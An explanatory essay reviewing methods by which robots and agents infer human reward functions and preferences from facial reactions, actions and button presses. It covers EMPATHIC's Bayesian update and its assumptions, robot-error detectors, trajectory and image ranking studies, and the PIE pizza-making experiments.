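Weak estimates add up as long as they are right more often than wrong. Suppose two candidate reward functions differ only in which of two object types is worth more. Suppose also that each reaction to one of these objects multiplies or divides the odds for the true candidate by 4/3, and that the mapping favours the true candidate 60% of the time. After 20 reactions, typically 12 right and 8 wrong, the odds are only about 3 to 1, but after 100 they are about 315 to 1.

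A confident mistake can undo much of this progress. If the mapping gives 0.90 to the wrong reward and 0.01 to the right one, the odds in favour of the right one fall by a factor of 90, and it takes about 16 mild estimates in the right direction to offset this. A mapping that is often wrong should therefore produce less extreme probabilities.

### Acting before the ranking is settled

After the two events in the example, the most probable candidate has a probability of only 0.41, so it is more likely to be wrong than right. But the two candidates that rank A first have a combined probability of 0.66, and the bus would drive almost the same way under either. They differ only in whether B or C is worse to hit, which matters if the bus can't avoid both on its way to an A.

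Under this belief, the bus should head for A because it has the highest average reward. Reaching an A is worth 0.66 × 6 - 0.24 × 1 - 0.10 × 5, or about 3.2 points. A C is worth about -0.6 and a B about -2.6.

EMPATHIC follows a near-optimal policy for the most likely candidate instead of calculating these averages. This is simpler and usually leads to the same choice, but the two methods can disagree. For example, if one candidate that ranks B first has a probability of 0.35, and the two that rank A first have 0.30 and 0.25, the bus drives to B even though A has a 55% chance of being the best type.

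### The derivation

Cui and colleagues derive the update from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. They write m for the candidate reward function, q for the event (here, the type of object reached) and x for the observer's reaction. The program needs P(m | q, x), the probability of a candidate given the event and the reaction. Writing the joint probability of all three in two ways gives

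P(m | q, x) P(q | x) P(x) = P(q | x, m) P(x | m) P(m).

Cui and colleagues then assume that P(x | m) = P(x), meaning that the reaction is independent of the candidate. This cancels one term on each side. P(q | x) is the same for every candidate, so it disappears when the program normalises, leaving

P(m | q, x) ∝ P(q | x, m) P(m).

P(m) is the belief before the event, and the mapping gives P(q | x, m). For example, if a candidate assigns +6 to passengers, the probability that the event was a passenger is the probability the mapping gives to +6.

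Cui and colleagues justify the independence assumption by saying that the observer sees the reward. This supports the narrower claim that once the reward for an event is known, the rest of the candidate reward function has no effect on the reaction, but it doesn't show that reactions in general are independent of the candidate. They do not pursue this point. The following analysis of the assumptions is not theirs, and its numbers are invented.

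### When some events are more common

Suppose 80% of the objects the bus reaches are of type A. An observer for whom A is worth +6 has reason to be pleased most of the time, while one for whom A is worth -5 has reason to frown. Their reactions over the whole game will differ greatly, so P(x | m) does depend on the candidate.

If the bus reaches all three types equally often, a third of the rewards are +6, a third are -1 and a third are -5 under every candidate. The mixture of reactions is then also the same for every candidate, so P(x | m) = P(x) holds. The assumption about reactions is therefore an assumption about how often each event occurs.

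A simple correction removes the need for equal frequencies. To update its belief, the program needs to know how probable the reaction is after each reward, P(x | r), where r is the reward class. But the mapping outputs the reverse, P(r | x), which also reflects how common each class was in its training data. Dividing by that frequency, P(r), leaves the part that the program needs:

P(x | r) ∝ P(r | x) / P(r).

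If half of the training events were passengers and a quarter were of each other type, a well-trained mapping gives a blank, uninformative face probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. Without the correction, every blank face doubles the odds that whatever the bus has just reached is worth +6. The correction makes the three numbers equal, so the belief doesn't change. In the example with A, B and C, it would lower the leading candidate's probability from 0.41 to 0.33, and the combined probability of the two candidates that rank A first from 0.66 to 0.53.

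The classes in the EMPATHIC recordings were probably close to equal, because the program picked the bus's target at random. Passengers may have been slightly more common. Under each of the two policies that target something else, running into a passenger counts as a loss of 1 point and running into the remaining type of object as a loss of 5, so the bus would be more likely to run into a passenger by accident. The imbalance should be small on a grid where most routes have alternatives, but it would be much larger for a household robot whose training recordings showed it doing the right thing 95% of the time.

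### Reactions to the object instead of the reward

A reaction may depend on what happened as well as on its value. In all the Robotaxi recordings, passengers earned $6 and parked cars cost $5, so the mapping may have learned how people look when they watch a car crash instead of how they look when they lose money. The tests in Robotaxi can't distinguish between the two because they use the same game and rewards.

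Researchers could check whether the mapping had learned to recognise reactions to money by paying half of the observers for crashes and charging them for passengers. If it had, it would infer opposite rankings for the two groups. The can-sorting task provides a little evidence on this question, since it has no cars or passengers.

### Reactions that depend on earlier ones

The program multiplies its probabilities after every event, as if each reaction were new evidence. But the mapping uses up to 3.6 seconds of video after an event. The bus sometimes reaches another object within that time, so a single long frown can count against both objects.

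Double-counting makes the program too confident. Counting both reactions in the earlier example twice would add no new evidence, but it would raise the leading candidate's probability from 0.41 to 0.63 and the combined probability of the two candidates that rank A first from 0.66 to 0.85.

Reactions to events that are further apart can also be related. *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (Liu, Parreira and Ju, 2025) describes how people respond when a robot fails several times in a row. At first they are confused and change how they speak to it. Later they show frustration, for example by raising their eyebrows, pursing their lips or sounding impatient. The reaction to the third mistake is therefore partly a reaction to the first two, so a mapping that treats every event separately may overestimate how bad the third one was.

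People may also stop reacting to the robot. In *Calling for Backup* (2026), a robot repeatedly failed to understand children's instructions, and some of the children temporarily ignored it or went to find an adult. A robot that learns from faces would then get little feedback when it most needed correction. In the REACT recordings, Candon and colleagues found that the history of an interaction is an important influence on people's nonverbal reactions to a robot, so a mapping that ignores this history may be wrong even for people who keep taking part.

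One way to limit overconfidence is to raise each of the mapping's probabilities to a power between 0 and 1 before multiplying. A power of 1/2 would exactly cancel the double-counting in the example. But the program then learns more slowly from reactions that are independent. Choosing a good power would require recordings of people watching long sequences of events.

### When the agent starts to improve

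The bus in the training recordings chose its targets at random, but a bus that learns from its observer changes which events she sees. Once it ranks passengers first, it mostly picks up passengers. This needn't bias the belief. The program chooses its route using its own belief, without access to the observer's preferences, so reaching a passenger is not in itself evidence about what she wants. The correction for frequency uses the mix of events in the training data, not the mix in the current game.

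Once the bus drives well enough to hit only passengers, the system stops learning about the two penalties. The two candidate reward functions that rank passengers first both assign them +6, so each pickup multiplies both candidates' probabilities by the same number. If those probabilities are 0.45 and 0.40 at that point, they can rise only to about 0.53 and 0.47, however many passengers the bus picks up, because their ratio never changes.

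This does little harm in Robotaxi, where the bus rarely has to choose between a roadblock and a parked car. More serious errors tend to correct themselves. For example, a bus that wrongly ranks roadblocks first keeps driving into them, so the observer keeps having reason to frown.

Reactions may also change as the driving improves. An observer who nodded at the first passenger may sit still for the tenth because she now expects the bus to pick them up. If people in the training data kept a straight face more often after small losses than after gains, the mapping might give a blank face a probability of 0.42 if a passenger is worth -1 and 0.30 if a passenger is worth +6. Ten blank faces would then reduce odds of 29 to 1 in favour of +6 to about even. Good driving could therefore weaken the bus's belief in the correct value, at least until the bus tried something else and got a stronger reaction.

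Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out changing expectations. They also expect learning to proceed differently when the agent adapts its behaviour to a live observer.

### Ranking objects from recordings

In their first test of the update, published in 2020, Cui and colleagues used the recordings they had set aside, one episode from each of the 17 participants. For each episode, the program started with a uniform prior, updated it using the reactions to all the events, and chose the most probable ranking. Training a neural network involves some randomness, so they trained the mapping four times and averaged the results.

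They then used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the participants' values of Kendall's τ with 0, the average for guessing. The test ranks participants by how far their τ is from 0 and checks whether the positive values outweigh the negative ones. The result was significant (p = 0.0024), which means that if the mapping had been guessing, a result at least this extreme would occur in about 1 in 400 tests. A version of the mapping trained without the gesture annotations also did better than guessing (p = 0.0207, or about 1 in 50 tests).

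The mapping therefore extracted information from the faces, but a p-value doesn't measure how much. A modest advantage can be highly significant if it is consistent across people. The result also doesn't show that the mapping is better than the best human viewer, because the viewers watched shortened versions of other episodes and the mapping had trained on other recordings of the same 17 people.

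### Starting from the wrong belief

A robot's designer may start with a mistaken idea of what people want. To test whether reactions could correct it, Cui and colleagues repeated the inference with six priors. One was uniform. Each of the others gave a chosen share of the probability to one ranking and divided the rest equally among the remaining rankings. The favoured ranking was the correct one, its exact reverse, or the second-best, which puts passengers first but swaps the two penalties.

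For this test, they pooled the mapping's estimates from all held-out episodes, drew events from the pool at random and updated the belief after each one. They repeated this 100 times for each prior. After every event, they recorded the τ of the most likely ranking and how far the whole belief was from a target distribution, which gave the correct ranking the highest probability and less similar rankings lower probabilities.

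With four of the six priors, the program eventually found the correct ranking. The hardest prior to overcome was a 90% belief in the second-best ranking, even though that ranking is much closer to the truth than the reverse one, probably because people react so similarly to the two penalties. With this prior, the other five rankings start at 2% each, so the second-best ranking starts out 45 times as likely as the correct one. If each crash improved the correct ranking's odds against it by 10% on average, the program would need 40 crashes to consider the two equally likely. If each event improved those odds by 50%, as might happen when the program is learning whether passengers are good or bad, ten events would be enough.

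Cui and colleagues note that the belief converges on the correct ranking faster if the program gives more weight to the mapping's estimates. This amounts to counting each reaction more than once, so it would also speed up convergence on a wrong ranking when the mapping is wrong about an observer's expressions. They conclude that the inference is sensitive to the prior and recommend a uniform prior unless there is a good reason to prefer another.

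The test was easier than learning from one person. Pooling mixes people whose faces are easy to interpret with people whose faces are hard to interpret, but a robot in someone's home may have to learn from one person whose face is hard to interpret. Drawing events at random also separates related reactions, which makes the independence assumption more realistic than it would be in a game.

### Learning from a live observer

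The live test, also from 2020, is the only one of the three EMPATHIC evaluations in which the agent learned while someone watched. Cui and colleagues trained one mapping on all their Robotaxi recordings and used it in the ten home sessions with unpaid friends, none of whom had contributed training data. Each friend watched one episode, in which the agent updated its belief from their reactions and drove the bus according to the most likely ranking.

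Nine of the ten episodes ended with a positive score, whereas a bus that chose its targets at random would roughly break even on average. Eight scores were significantly higher than those of a random policy. A binomial test gave a p-value of 0.0134, close to the 1.1% chance of getting nine or more heads in ten coin tosses.

In seven of the ten episodes, the final belief favoured rankings that lead to the best behaviour, driving to passengers. Two of the six rankings put passengers first, so by chance this would happen in about a third of episodes, and the chance of it happening in at least seven of ten would be about 2%. Nine scores were positive, so at least two buses made money even though their final belief favoured the wrong kind of object. They may have driven to passengers for part of the episode before the belief changed, or they may have been lucky.

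The program was sure of its answer in only three episodes. Cui and colleagues measured certainty with entropy, which is

H = -Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of candidate i. Entropy is 0 if one candidate has all the probability and ln 6, or about 1.79, if all six are equally likely. The belief at the end of the A, B and C example has an entropy of about 1.50. In the three episodes, the belief settled with low entropy on the two rankings that put passengers first. An even split between two candidates gives 0.69. A bus that has stopped hitting roadblocks and parked cars should end up with just this kind of belief, since passengers can't tell it which penalty is worse.

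These sessions are better evidence that the method can work with strangers than the held-out recordings are. Cui and colleagues nevertheless describe the support as moderate and the setting as informal. Ten episodes are few, and friends of the researchers may have been unusually expressive or may have known what the research was about. The study also did not compare the bus with one that learned the same way from meaningless input, such as a recording of someone else's face. Such a bus would still have settled on passengers some of the time, so the comparison would show how much of the improvement came from the observer.

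### Research since 2020

No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the live test. Cui and colleagues described it again in their 2021 demonstration paper, with the same ten participants, and Brad Knox presented his experiments with Cui and colleagues in a 2023 talk. The original videos are in an online archive, *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (2020), but access is restricted, so other researchers can't simply download them to try a different update rule or check how often each event occurred.

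Later projects have used parts of the method. In their webcam study of Space Invaders players, Candon and colleagues found that nonverbal reactions helped predict which behaviour people preferred, but they made the predictions after the games, and the agent kept no belief about the reward function. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* trained a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles using rewards decoded from brain signals. The arm did better than one that received only occasional rewards and about as well as one with a detailed reward function, but it did not use the signals to choose among candidate reward functions.

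The closest successor, *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses people's actions instead of their faces. Qiping Zhang, joint first author of the EMPATHIC paper, is also one of its authors. In the study, a robot handed over ingredients while a person assembled pizzas. Each person had a preference about the work, such as putting the cheese on before the sauce or keeping only one ingredient on the table at a time. The robot had to infer eight weights that described these preferences.

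As in EMPATHIC, the program multiplies the probabilities of everything the person has done so far. If she adds cheese first, weights that favour cheese before sauce become more probable. She can also press buttons to approve or disapprove of the robot's actions. The program models her as choosing action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βR(s, a)), where R is her reward and β measures how consistently she picks the best option. If one of two actions is better by 1 point, someone with a β of 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 10 chooses it almost always.

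The robot's assumed β determines how much each choice changes its belief. In simulations, Candon and colleagues found that a wrong assumption about the person's actions significantly increased the error in the inferred weights. The increase was greatest when the robot assumed a β of 10 for a simulated person whose real β was 1. The robot then treated careless choices as strong evidence of the person's preferences, much as EMPATHIC would if its mapping were overconfident.

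Twenty-one people then each made three pizzas with a real robot. Candon and colleagues used a practice pizza to estimate β separately for each person, a calibration step that EMPATHIC lacks. A similar step for facial reactions could record a person's responses to a few events whose value to that person is already known.

| Feedback used | Average error in the inferred weights | Robot actions that conflicted with the preference |
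|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 1.005 | 47% |
| Person's own actions only | 0.911 | 33% |
| Both | 0.849 | 36% |

Combining the two kinds of feedback gave the lowest error in the weights, but using only the person's own actions led to slightly fewer conflicts. The overall difference in error between the three methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and Candon and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it. In simulations with ten pizzas each, combined feedback gave an error of only 0.15. This suggests that real people are much harder to learn from than simulated ones, although the real people made fewer pizzas.

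The program analysed the data after the sessions, so the robot didn't adapt while people were working with it. Candon's dissertation of September 2026 brings these projects together but still treats facial expressions and preference learning separately. It uses facial expressions to predict which behaviour someone prefers, but updates the robot's belief from actions and button presses.

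## Judging mistakes, whole trajectories and whole behaviours

EMPATHIC can infer which reward function an observer holds only if it has separate events and a reaction to each. A robot can often manage with a coarser judgement, such as whether it has just made a mistake, which of several motions people liked best, or which of two styles of help someone prefers. Software can then combine more video for each judgement, and it doesn't have to distinguish a small loss from a large one.

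### Detecting mistakes

A mistake detector only has to determine whether something has just gone wrong. If so, the robot can stop, apologise or ask for help, even with no other information about the person's preferences. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, recorded how people's facial action units changed when a non-humanoid robot made an unexpected technical error. They then built a model to detect the error and estimate when it had happened, which the robot needs in order to undo the right action.

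In *The Bystander Affect Detection (BAD) Dataset for Failure Detection in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Bremers, Parreira and colleagues (2023) studied bystanders, people who are near a robot but not using it. Participants watched 46 short videos online while a webcam recorded their faces. In 40 of the videos a person or a machine failed at something, and in the other six the task went well. The researchers recruited 109 people and kept 54, who supplied 2,452 recordings. They excluded the rest for watching too few videos or because of technical problems such as bad lighting.

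The same failure made some people laugh and others look worried. Some reacted before the failure because they expected it, and some never reacted. The participants also had nothing at stake, and those who laughed at a failure might not have laughed if it had affected them.

Bremers and colleagues trained a small neural network, BADNet, to classify single video frames as "reaction to failure" or "neutral". They tried three ways of labelling the frames.

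| Labelling method | Frames labelled as reactions | Frames labelled as neutral | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | Those in which researchers saw a reaction | All others | 95 |
| By video | All frames from six failure videos | All frames from the six videos without a failure | 95 |
| By time | A sample from after the failure | A sample from before it | 90 |

These scores are high, but the training and test frames came from the same people, and probably from the same recordings. Frames a few tenths of a second apart are almost identical, so a network can classify a test frame by matching it to a training frame, without learning anything that applies to new people. The hand-labelled version's task was also easier than detecting failures, because it only had to recognise that someone was reacting, and people react to jokes and successes too.

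*ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a version of BADNet on new people. ERR@HRI is a series of competitions to detect robot errors from human behaviour. For the 2026 edition, the organisers released BAD videos of 45 people, 36 for training and nine for testing, and trained the model as a baseline for the teams to beat. On the nine new people, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on failure clips and on clips without a failure) was 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

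The published scores imply that the network correctly classified 259 of the 283 clips with a failure but only 4 of the 43 clips without one. It predicted "failure" for 92% of the clips with a failure and 91% of those without. Its overall accuracy was about 81%, whereas predicting "failure" for every clip would have given about 87%.

The new faces are probably only part of the reason for this result. The network classified each one-second window of video, and the most common label became the label for the whole clip, which lasted about 15 seconds on average. If a robot drops a tray ten seconds into a 15-second clip, about two thirds of the windows come before the accident, so a perfect detector of reactions would label most of them "no failure" and get the clip wrong. The scoring rule therefore favours a network that predicts "failure" from the start. The baseline did roughly that, since its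 first "failure" prediction in a failure clip came on average 9% of the way through, or after about 1.4 seconds.

Three teams submitted valid models, and each beat the baseline on at least one task. Parreira and colleagues don't give the teams' scores. A model could beat this baseline and still be far too inaccurate for a robot to rely on.

The competition also included a dataset called Bad Idea, which tests whether facial reactions can be used to predict a mistake before it happens. Its 29 participants watched videos that stopped just before the outcome, then predicted whether things would end well or badly. A robot that could detect such expectations might stop before it knocked over a glass. The baseline had a balanced accuracy of 57% on 180 clips from six new people, which is slightly better than guessing. With so few clips and people, some of that advantage may be luck. The clips are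 also only about two seconds long.

Earlier editions of the competition gave teams other evidence besides faces. *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Parreira and colleagues, 2024) gave teams measurements of each person's face, speech and posture from sessions in which 23 people talked to a robotic well-being coach. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Stiber and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 42 people talking to a robot or a voice assistant, and added transcripts. Two of the nine registered teams submitted models, and both beat the baseline. Speech should make the problem easier, since someone who repeats an instruction more slowly has probably been misunderstood. But good results with speech are weak evidence of how well a robot could do with faces alone.

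False alarms are a serious problem for any detector of this kind. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, point out that reactions are ambiguous without context, which leads to false alarms, and that most earlier researchers evaluated their detectors on recordings. Suppose a robot makes a mistake in 5 of every 100 actions, and its detector catches 80% of mistakes but also raises an alarm after 20% of correct actions. It will raise 23 alarms per 100 actions, only four of them justified. If the robot apologised after every alarm, it would soon irritate its owner, and that irritation would appear in the facial reactions the detector reads. But the severity of an error influences how people respond, so a detector may be more reliable for the mistakes that matter most.

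Brain signals can show that a person has noticed a mistake even when their face doesn't. The 2025 work that trained a simulated robot arm from brain signals uses error-related potentials, brief changes in the brain's electrical activity after someone notices an error. Electrodes on the scalp can pick these up, and a decoder uses them to estimate how likely it is that the robot made a mistake. But the person has to wear the electrodes, whereas a camera can record their face from across the room. Brain signals can also be hard to interpret in new people, as Santaniello and colleagues found when they measured blood flow in the brain.

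### Ranking whole trajectories

Cui and colleagues tested whether a mapping trained on Robotaxi could rank the robot arm's eight can-sorting trajectories. In Robotaxi, each reward comes at the exact moment the bus reaches an object, and the mapping uses a window of up to 3.6 seconds of video from that moment on. The arm receives a new motor command every 25 milliseconds, but nobody reacts to a single command. Cui and colleagues suspect that people react to the whole action of picking up and placing an object, so the relevant reactions may not fit into one window. An observer might frown when the arm reaches for a bottle, while it carries the bottle, or when the bottle lands in the bin.

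They therefore changed both the mapping and the way they used it. They removed the part of the loss function that distinguishes +6, -1 and -5, and kept the part that distinguishes positive from negative. The retrained mapping gives each pooled frame a positivity score, an estimate of how likely that stretch of reaction is to express approval. The score for one person's reaction to a whole trajectory is the average over its N pooled frames:

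S = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Here p₁ is the positivity score of the first pooled frame, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Cui and colleagues averaged S over everyone who had watched a trajectory to get its overall score.

*Learning Reward Functions from Observers' Facial Reactions to Robot Behaviour* justifies averaging over frames by treating each trajectory as one long action. It assumes that a single hidden state, the observer's opinion of that action, produces all her reactions to it. Each frame is then a noisy measurement of that opinion, and averaging reduces the noise.

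An observer's opinion can change partway through a trajectory. Cui and colleagues divide the motions into reaching, grasping, transferring, placing and retracting, and they count reaching for the wrong object as a mistake but retracting from it as correct. Someone may frown at the first and relax at the second, and averaging over the trajectory mixes the two reactions.

Averaging also dilutes short reactions. Suppose a trajectory has 50 pooled frames, and the mapping gives a neutral face a score of 0.12 and a frown 0.02. A frown lasting ten frames, or about three seconds, lowers the average only from 0.12 to 0.10. Most frames in a trajectory show no particular reaction, and the mapping never learned to score them because it was trained only on windows that began with a reward.

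| Objects involved in the trajectory | Average positivity score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| A red bottle followed by a can | 0.163 | 1st |
| Waterloo can | 0.156 | 2nd |
| White can | 0.138 | 3rd |
| Yellow can | 0.087 | 6th |
| Red bottle alone | 0.107 | 4th |
| Brown box | 0.097 | 5th |
| Green box | 0.073 | 7th |
| White box | 0.045 | 8th |

The three highest scores all belong to trajectories that involve a can, which is encouraging because observers earned money only when the arm recycled cans. The yellow can came sixth, below a bottle and a box. The object names alone don't determine the true ranking, because in some trajectories the arm put nothing in the bin. Cui and colleagues compared the order of the scores with the trajectories' actual returns (+2, 0 or -1) and found a Kendall's τ of 0.70 (p = 0.034). Without ties, this would mean that 85% of the pairs were in the right order, but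 that figure is only approximate here because eight trajectories with three possible returns produce many ties.

This result is the best evidence that the mapping learned something more general than how people react to Robotaxi. The training data included no can-sorting recordings, so some of the facial reactions the mapping learned to recognise in Robotaxi must also occur when people watch a robot arm. However, the result may not hold for new people, because all the observers had contributed Robotaxi recordings to the training data.

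The τ of 0.70 also comes from pooling. Fourteen people watched seven trajectories each, so each score in the table averages about 12 people's reactions. Averaging cancels much of the variation between individuals, but a robot in someone's home may have only one observer. Pooling is better suited to a manufacturer, who could show several versions of a motion to a small test audience and keep the one with the highest score.

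The comparison between trajectories may not be quite fair either, since each person missed one of the eight. If someone with an unusually cheerful resting face missed the white box, its average would be lower for that reason alone. Subtracting each person's average score before pooling would reduce this problem.

Finally, a robot could use the scores to choose among motions it already has, but not to decide whether any of them is good enough, because there is no clear dividing line between good and bad scores. All eight are far below 0.5, so if they were accurate probabilities of approval, even the best trajectory would have mostly displeased its audience.

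### Predicting which behaviour someone prefers

A trajectory in the can-sorting task lasts less than 20 seconds, whereas Candon and colleagues asked their 194 Space Invaders players to judge the behaviour of a computer-controlled partner over a whole game. In one game, the partner came to help while it still had its own enemies to shoot. In the other, it finished its own side before helping. Of the players, 116 (60%) preferred the late helper, 50 (26%) preferred the early helper, and 28 (14%) had no preference.

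Candon and colleagues trained four types of classifier to predict these answers. All four took summary statistics of the player's gaze, head movements and action units during each game, such as the average and maximum intensity of a smile. Some versions compared the player's face while the partner was on her side of the screen with her face at other times.

The classifiers also received the player's answers to a survey given after each game, for example about how competent or annoying the partner was. In the evaluation, each prediction came from a classifier trained on the other 193 people, so these results, unlike those for can sorting, measure performance on people who weren't in the training data.

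The score is the average F1 for the three possible answers and ranges from 0 to 1. A program that always predicts "late" scores 0.25, because it never gets the other two answers right. Guessing at random in proportion to the true frequencies scores 0.33.

| Type of classifier | Survey answers | Survey answers and reactions | Best score with added context | Context that gave the best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
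| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 | Game data |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.59 | Game data and personal details |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 | Game data and personal details |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.54 | Personal details |

Adding reactions helped three of the four classifiers but hurt the nearest-neighbour method, which predicts a person's answer from those of the most similar people in the training data. Candon and colleagues suspect that the large number of features and a few people with unusual reactions caused the drop. Features unrelated to the preference make it harder to find people who are similar in relevant ways.

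Every number in the table is the best score from several versions of a classifier, and the number of versions differed between columns. The survey answers could be supplied in four ways and the reactions in 20, so combining them allowed up to 80 versions of each classifier, compared with four for survey answers alone. If reactions were useless and each version's score varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 80 would beat the best of four by about 0.03 on average. This is as large as the gains for the random forest and the multilayer perceptron.

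The real versions have a lot in common, so the bias is probably smaller than that, and the support vector machine's gain of 0.06 is harder to attribute to it. Candon and colleagues also put the reactions at a disadvantage by tuning the classifiers' settings using only survey answers and then keeping those settings for all the other inputs. The reactions probably helped a little, but testing the classifiers on a new group of players would be a much better check than comparing best scores.

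All the classifiers received survey answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well reactions work alone. One survey question was whether the player liked the partner's behaviour. Someone who has just answered that about both partners has almost stated her preference, so a robot that could ask such questions after every task would have little need for a camera. In a random forest that received every kind of input, the most important feature was whether the player liked the partner's behaviour, followed by how annoying she found the partner.

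The most important facial measurements are also puzzling. One group mostly measured blinking in the game with the late helper. Another measured the outer brow raiser, the lip corner depressor and the lip stretcher in the game with the early helper, but OpenFace measures the two lip movements poorly. Blinking may depend more on how hard someone is concentrating on the screen than on her opinion of her partner, although a partner who takes over some of the shooting could affect both.

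Adding game data, such as the final scores and how often the partner crossed the screen, raised the best score to 0.60. Candon and colleagues did not test game data without reactions, so the data may have made the faces easier to interpret, as they suggest, or may have been useful by themselves. For example, a player whose partner shot most of her enemies might resent the help whatever her face showed.

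### Choosing between images

Feng and colleagues did test faces alone, although their participants watched images on a screen instead of a robot. For their FERGI dataset, 33 people wrote prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion and looked at five images for each prompt. The website showed each image for five seconds while a webcam recorded the participant's face. Participants rated each image from 1 to 7 after seeing it and ranked all five at the end. The dataset contains reactions to 2,827 images.

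Individual action units were weak signs of what people thought. The strongest relationship was between lowered eyebrows (AU4) and low ratings, but the rank correlation was only -0.18, which means the two measures shared about 3% of the variation in their ranks. Smiles (AU12) had a correlation of only 0.08 with the rating but 0.14 with the rating's distance from the middle of the scale, so people smiled more at images they felt strongly about, including some very bad ones. Similarly, smiles in Robotaxi were not strongly linked to either good or bad events.

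Feng and colleagues combined 12 action units in a small neural network. For each unit, they took the highest intensity during the five seconds and subtracted the intensity in the first tenth of a second. This measures how much an expression grew but misses one that fades. Someone who is already smiling when the image appears and then stops gets a score close to zero for AU12.

The network turns these values into a single score, s, for each image. Its training uses a method called RankNet, which converts the difference between two scores into a probability that the person prefers image i to image j:

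P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(sᵢ - sⱼ)))

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%. Training raises the score of the image the person ranked higher and lowers the score of the other. The network therefore learns from people's rankings, without needing a measure of how much better one image is than the other.

Feng and colleagues tested the network on new people by leaving out one participant at a time. They also compared it with three programs that use the prompt and the image to predict which images people will like, and tried adding the facial score to each program's score.

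| Predictor | Pairs ordered correctly | Pairs ordered correctly with faces added |
|---|---|---|
| Faces alone | 59.4% | not applicable |
| ImageReward | 60.5% | 65.2% |
| HPS v2 | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| PickScore | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| All three programs combined | 65.8% | 68.6% |

Predictions from faces alone were almost as accurate as those from ImageReward, a program trained on a large collection of human judgements. The improvement in the last row is 2.8 percentage points, or about 106 more correct pairs out of 3,734. Feng and colleagues report that it is statistically significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats the pairs as independent when many came from the same person and shared an image. The uncertainty is therefore probably larger than the p-value indicates.

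The improvement makes sense because the two kinds of predictor use different information. A program that evaluates images can detect a badly drawn hand but has no information about what this person likes. Her face may show that she dislikes the image without revealing why. When Feng and colleagues selected the pairs about which each predictor was most confident, the pairs were similar for the three programs but different for the facial network.

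Even an accuracy of about 60% may be useful for training. Feng and colleagues point out that other researchers had used ImageReward to improve Stable Diffusion, and people preferred the improved model's images 59% of the time. Feng and colleagues did not retrain an image generator on facial reactions, so they did not test whether faces would work as well.

Matching a reaction to its cause would be harder for a robot than for the image website, which showed each image at a known time, with nothing else for five seconds. When a robot clears a table, one action runs into the next. The robot could pause after each action to wait for a reaction, but few people would want it to stop after every plate.

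### Combining reactions with other feedback

Facial reactions worked best in these studies when they supplemented other information. A robot could combine them with button presses and the person's own actions. Candon and colleagues developed a method for combining button presses with the person's actions, called PIE (Preference learning from Implicit and Explicit feedback), and tested it in the pizza-making study.

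PIE converts every piece of feedback into a choice between accepted and rejected actions. If the person approves of the robot's action, PIE accepts that action and rejects everything else the robot could have done. If she disapproves, it rejects the action and accepts all the alternatives. When she does something herself, it accepts her action and rejects the other things she could have done. The robot then looks for the preference weights, w, that make all the accepted sets as probable as possible. For one piece of feedback, the probability is

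P(accepted | w) = sum of B(a) over the accepted actions / sum of B(a) over all the actions.

B(a) is exp(β × reward of a). The reward has two parts. The robot already knows the part for progress towards the finished pizza, while the part for the person's preferences depends on w. PIE multiplies the probabilities for all the feedback so far. It uses separate values of β for button presses and the person's own actions, because someone may be more careful about one than the other.

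Suppose the robot is considering two sets of weights. Under the first, the person wants cheese on the pizza before sauce, and fetching cheese, sauce or olives is worth 2, 1 or 0 points. Under the second, she wants sauce first, and the values are 1, 2 and 0. The robot fetches sauce, and she presses the button for disapproval. With a β of 1, the probability of this is 0.76 under "cheese first" and 0.33 under "sauce first", so the press favours "cheese first" by about 2.3 to 1. Later, both ingredients are on the table and she adds the cheese. If her own actions have the same values, this favours "cheese first" by another 2.7 to 1. Together, the two pieces of feedback favour it by about 6 to 1.

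The second step works only if the same weights apply to the person and the robot. This is reasonable for the order of ingredients, since there is only one pizza, but it may be wrong for other preferences. For example, a cook who leaves jars all over the counter may still want her robot to put them away. PIE also treats a press of the approval button as evidence that the action was better than the alternatives, though the person may only mean that it was acceptable.

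In simulations, the average error in the weights was 0.15 with both kinds of feedback, compared with 0.25 for buttons alone and 0.24 for actions alone. But the simulated person pressed a button after every robot action and was never wrong. With the 21 real participants, who could press the buttons whenever they liked, the difference between the methods was not statistically significant.

PIE doesn't use faces. To add them, a developer would have to decide what a frown accepts and rejects, which is unclear because nobody chooses a frown from a list of options. One solution would be to treat it as an uncertain button press. If a reaction mapping estimates a probability q that the person disapproves, the contribution of her reaction could be

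q × P(disapproval | w) + (1 - q) × P(approval | w).

In the pizza example, if she frowns at the sauce instead of pressing the button and q is 0.7, the frown favours "cheese first" by only about 1.4 to 1, compared with 2.3 to 1 for the press. If q is 0.5, the reaction has no effect on the weights. This seems right for a signal that the mapping can't classify, provided its training data contained as much approval as disapproval.

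The mapping would also have to identify what she was frowning at. In the pizza study, the person and the robot act at the same time, so she may be frowning because she spilled the sauce. A developer could ignore reactions that come soon after the person's own mistakes, but the robot would then need to recognise those mistakes.

PIE would also double-count some feedback. If the observer frowns and presses the disapproval button, both express the same opinion, but PIE would multiply their probabilities as if they were independent evidence. The simplest remedy is to ignore her face whenever she presses a button. The robot could still use those moments as labelled examples of what her disapproval looks like, and so improve its reaction mapping for her as they worked.

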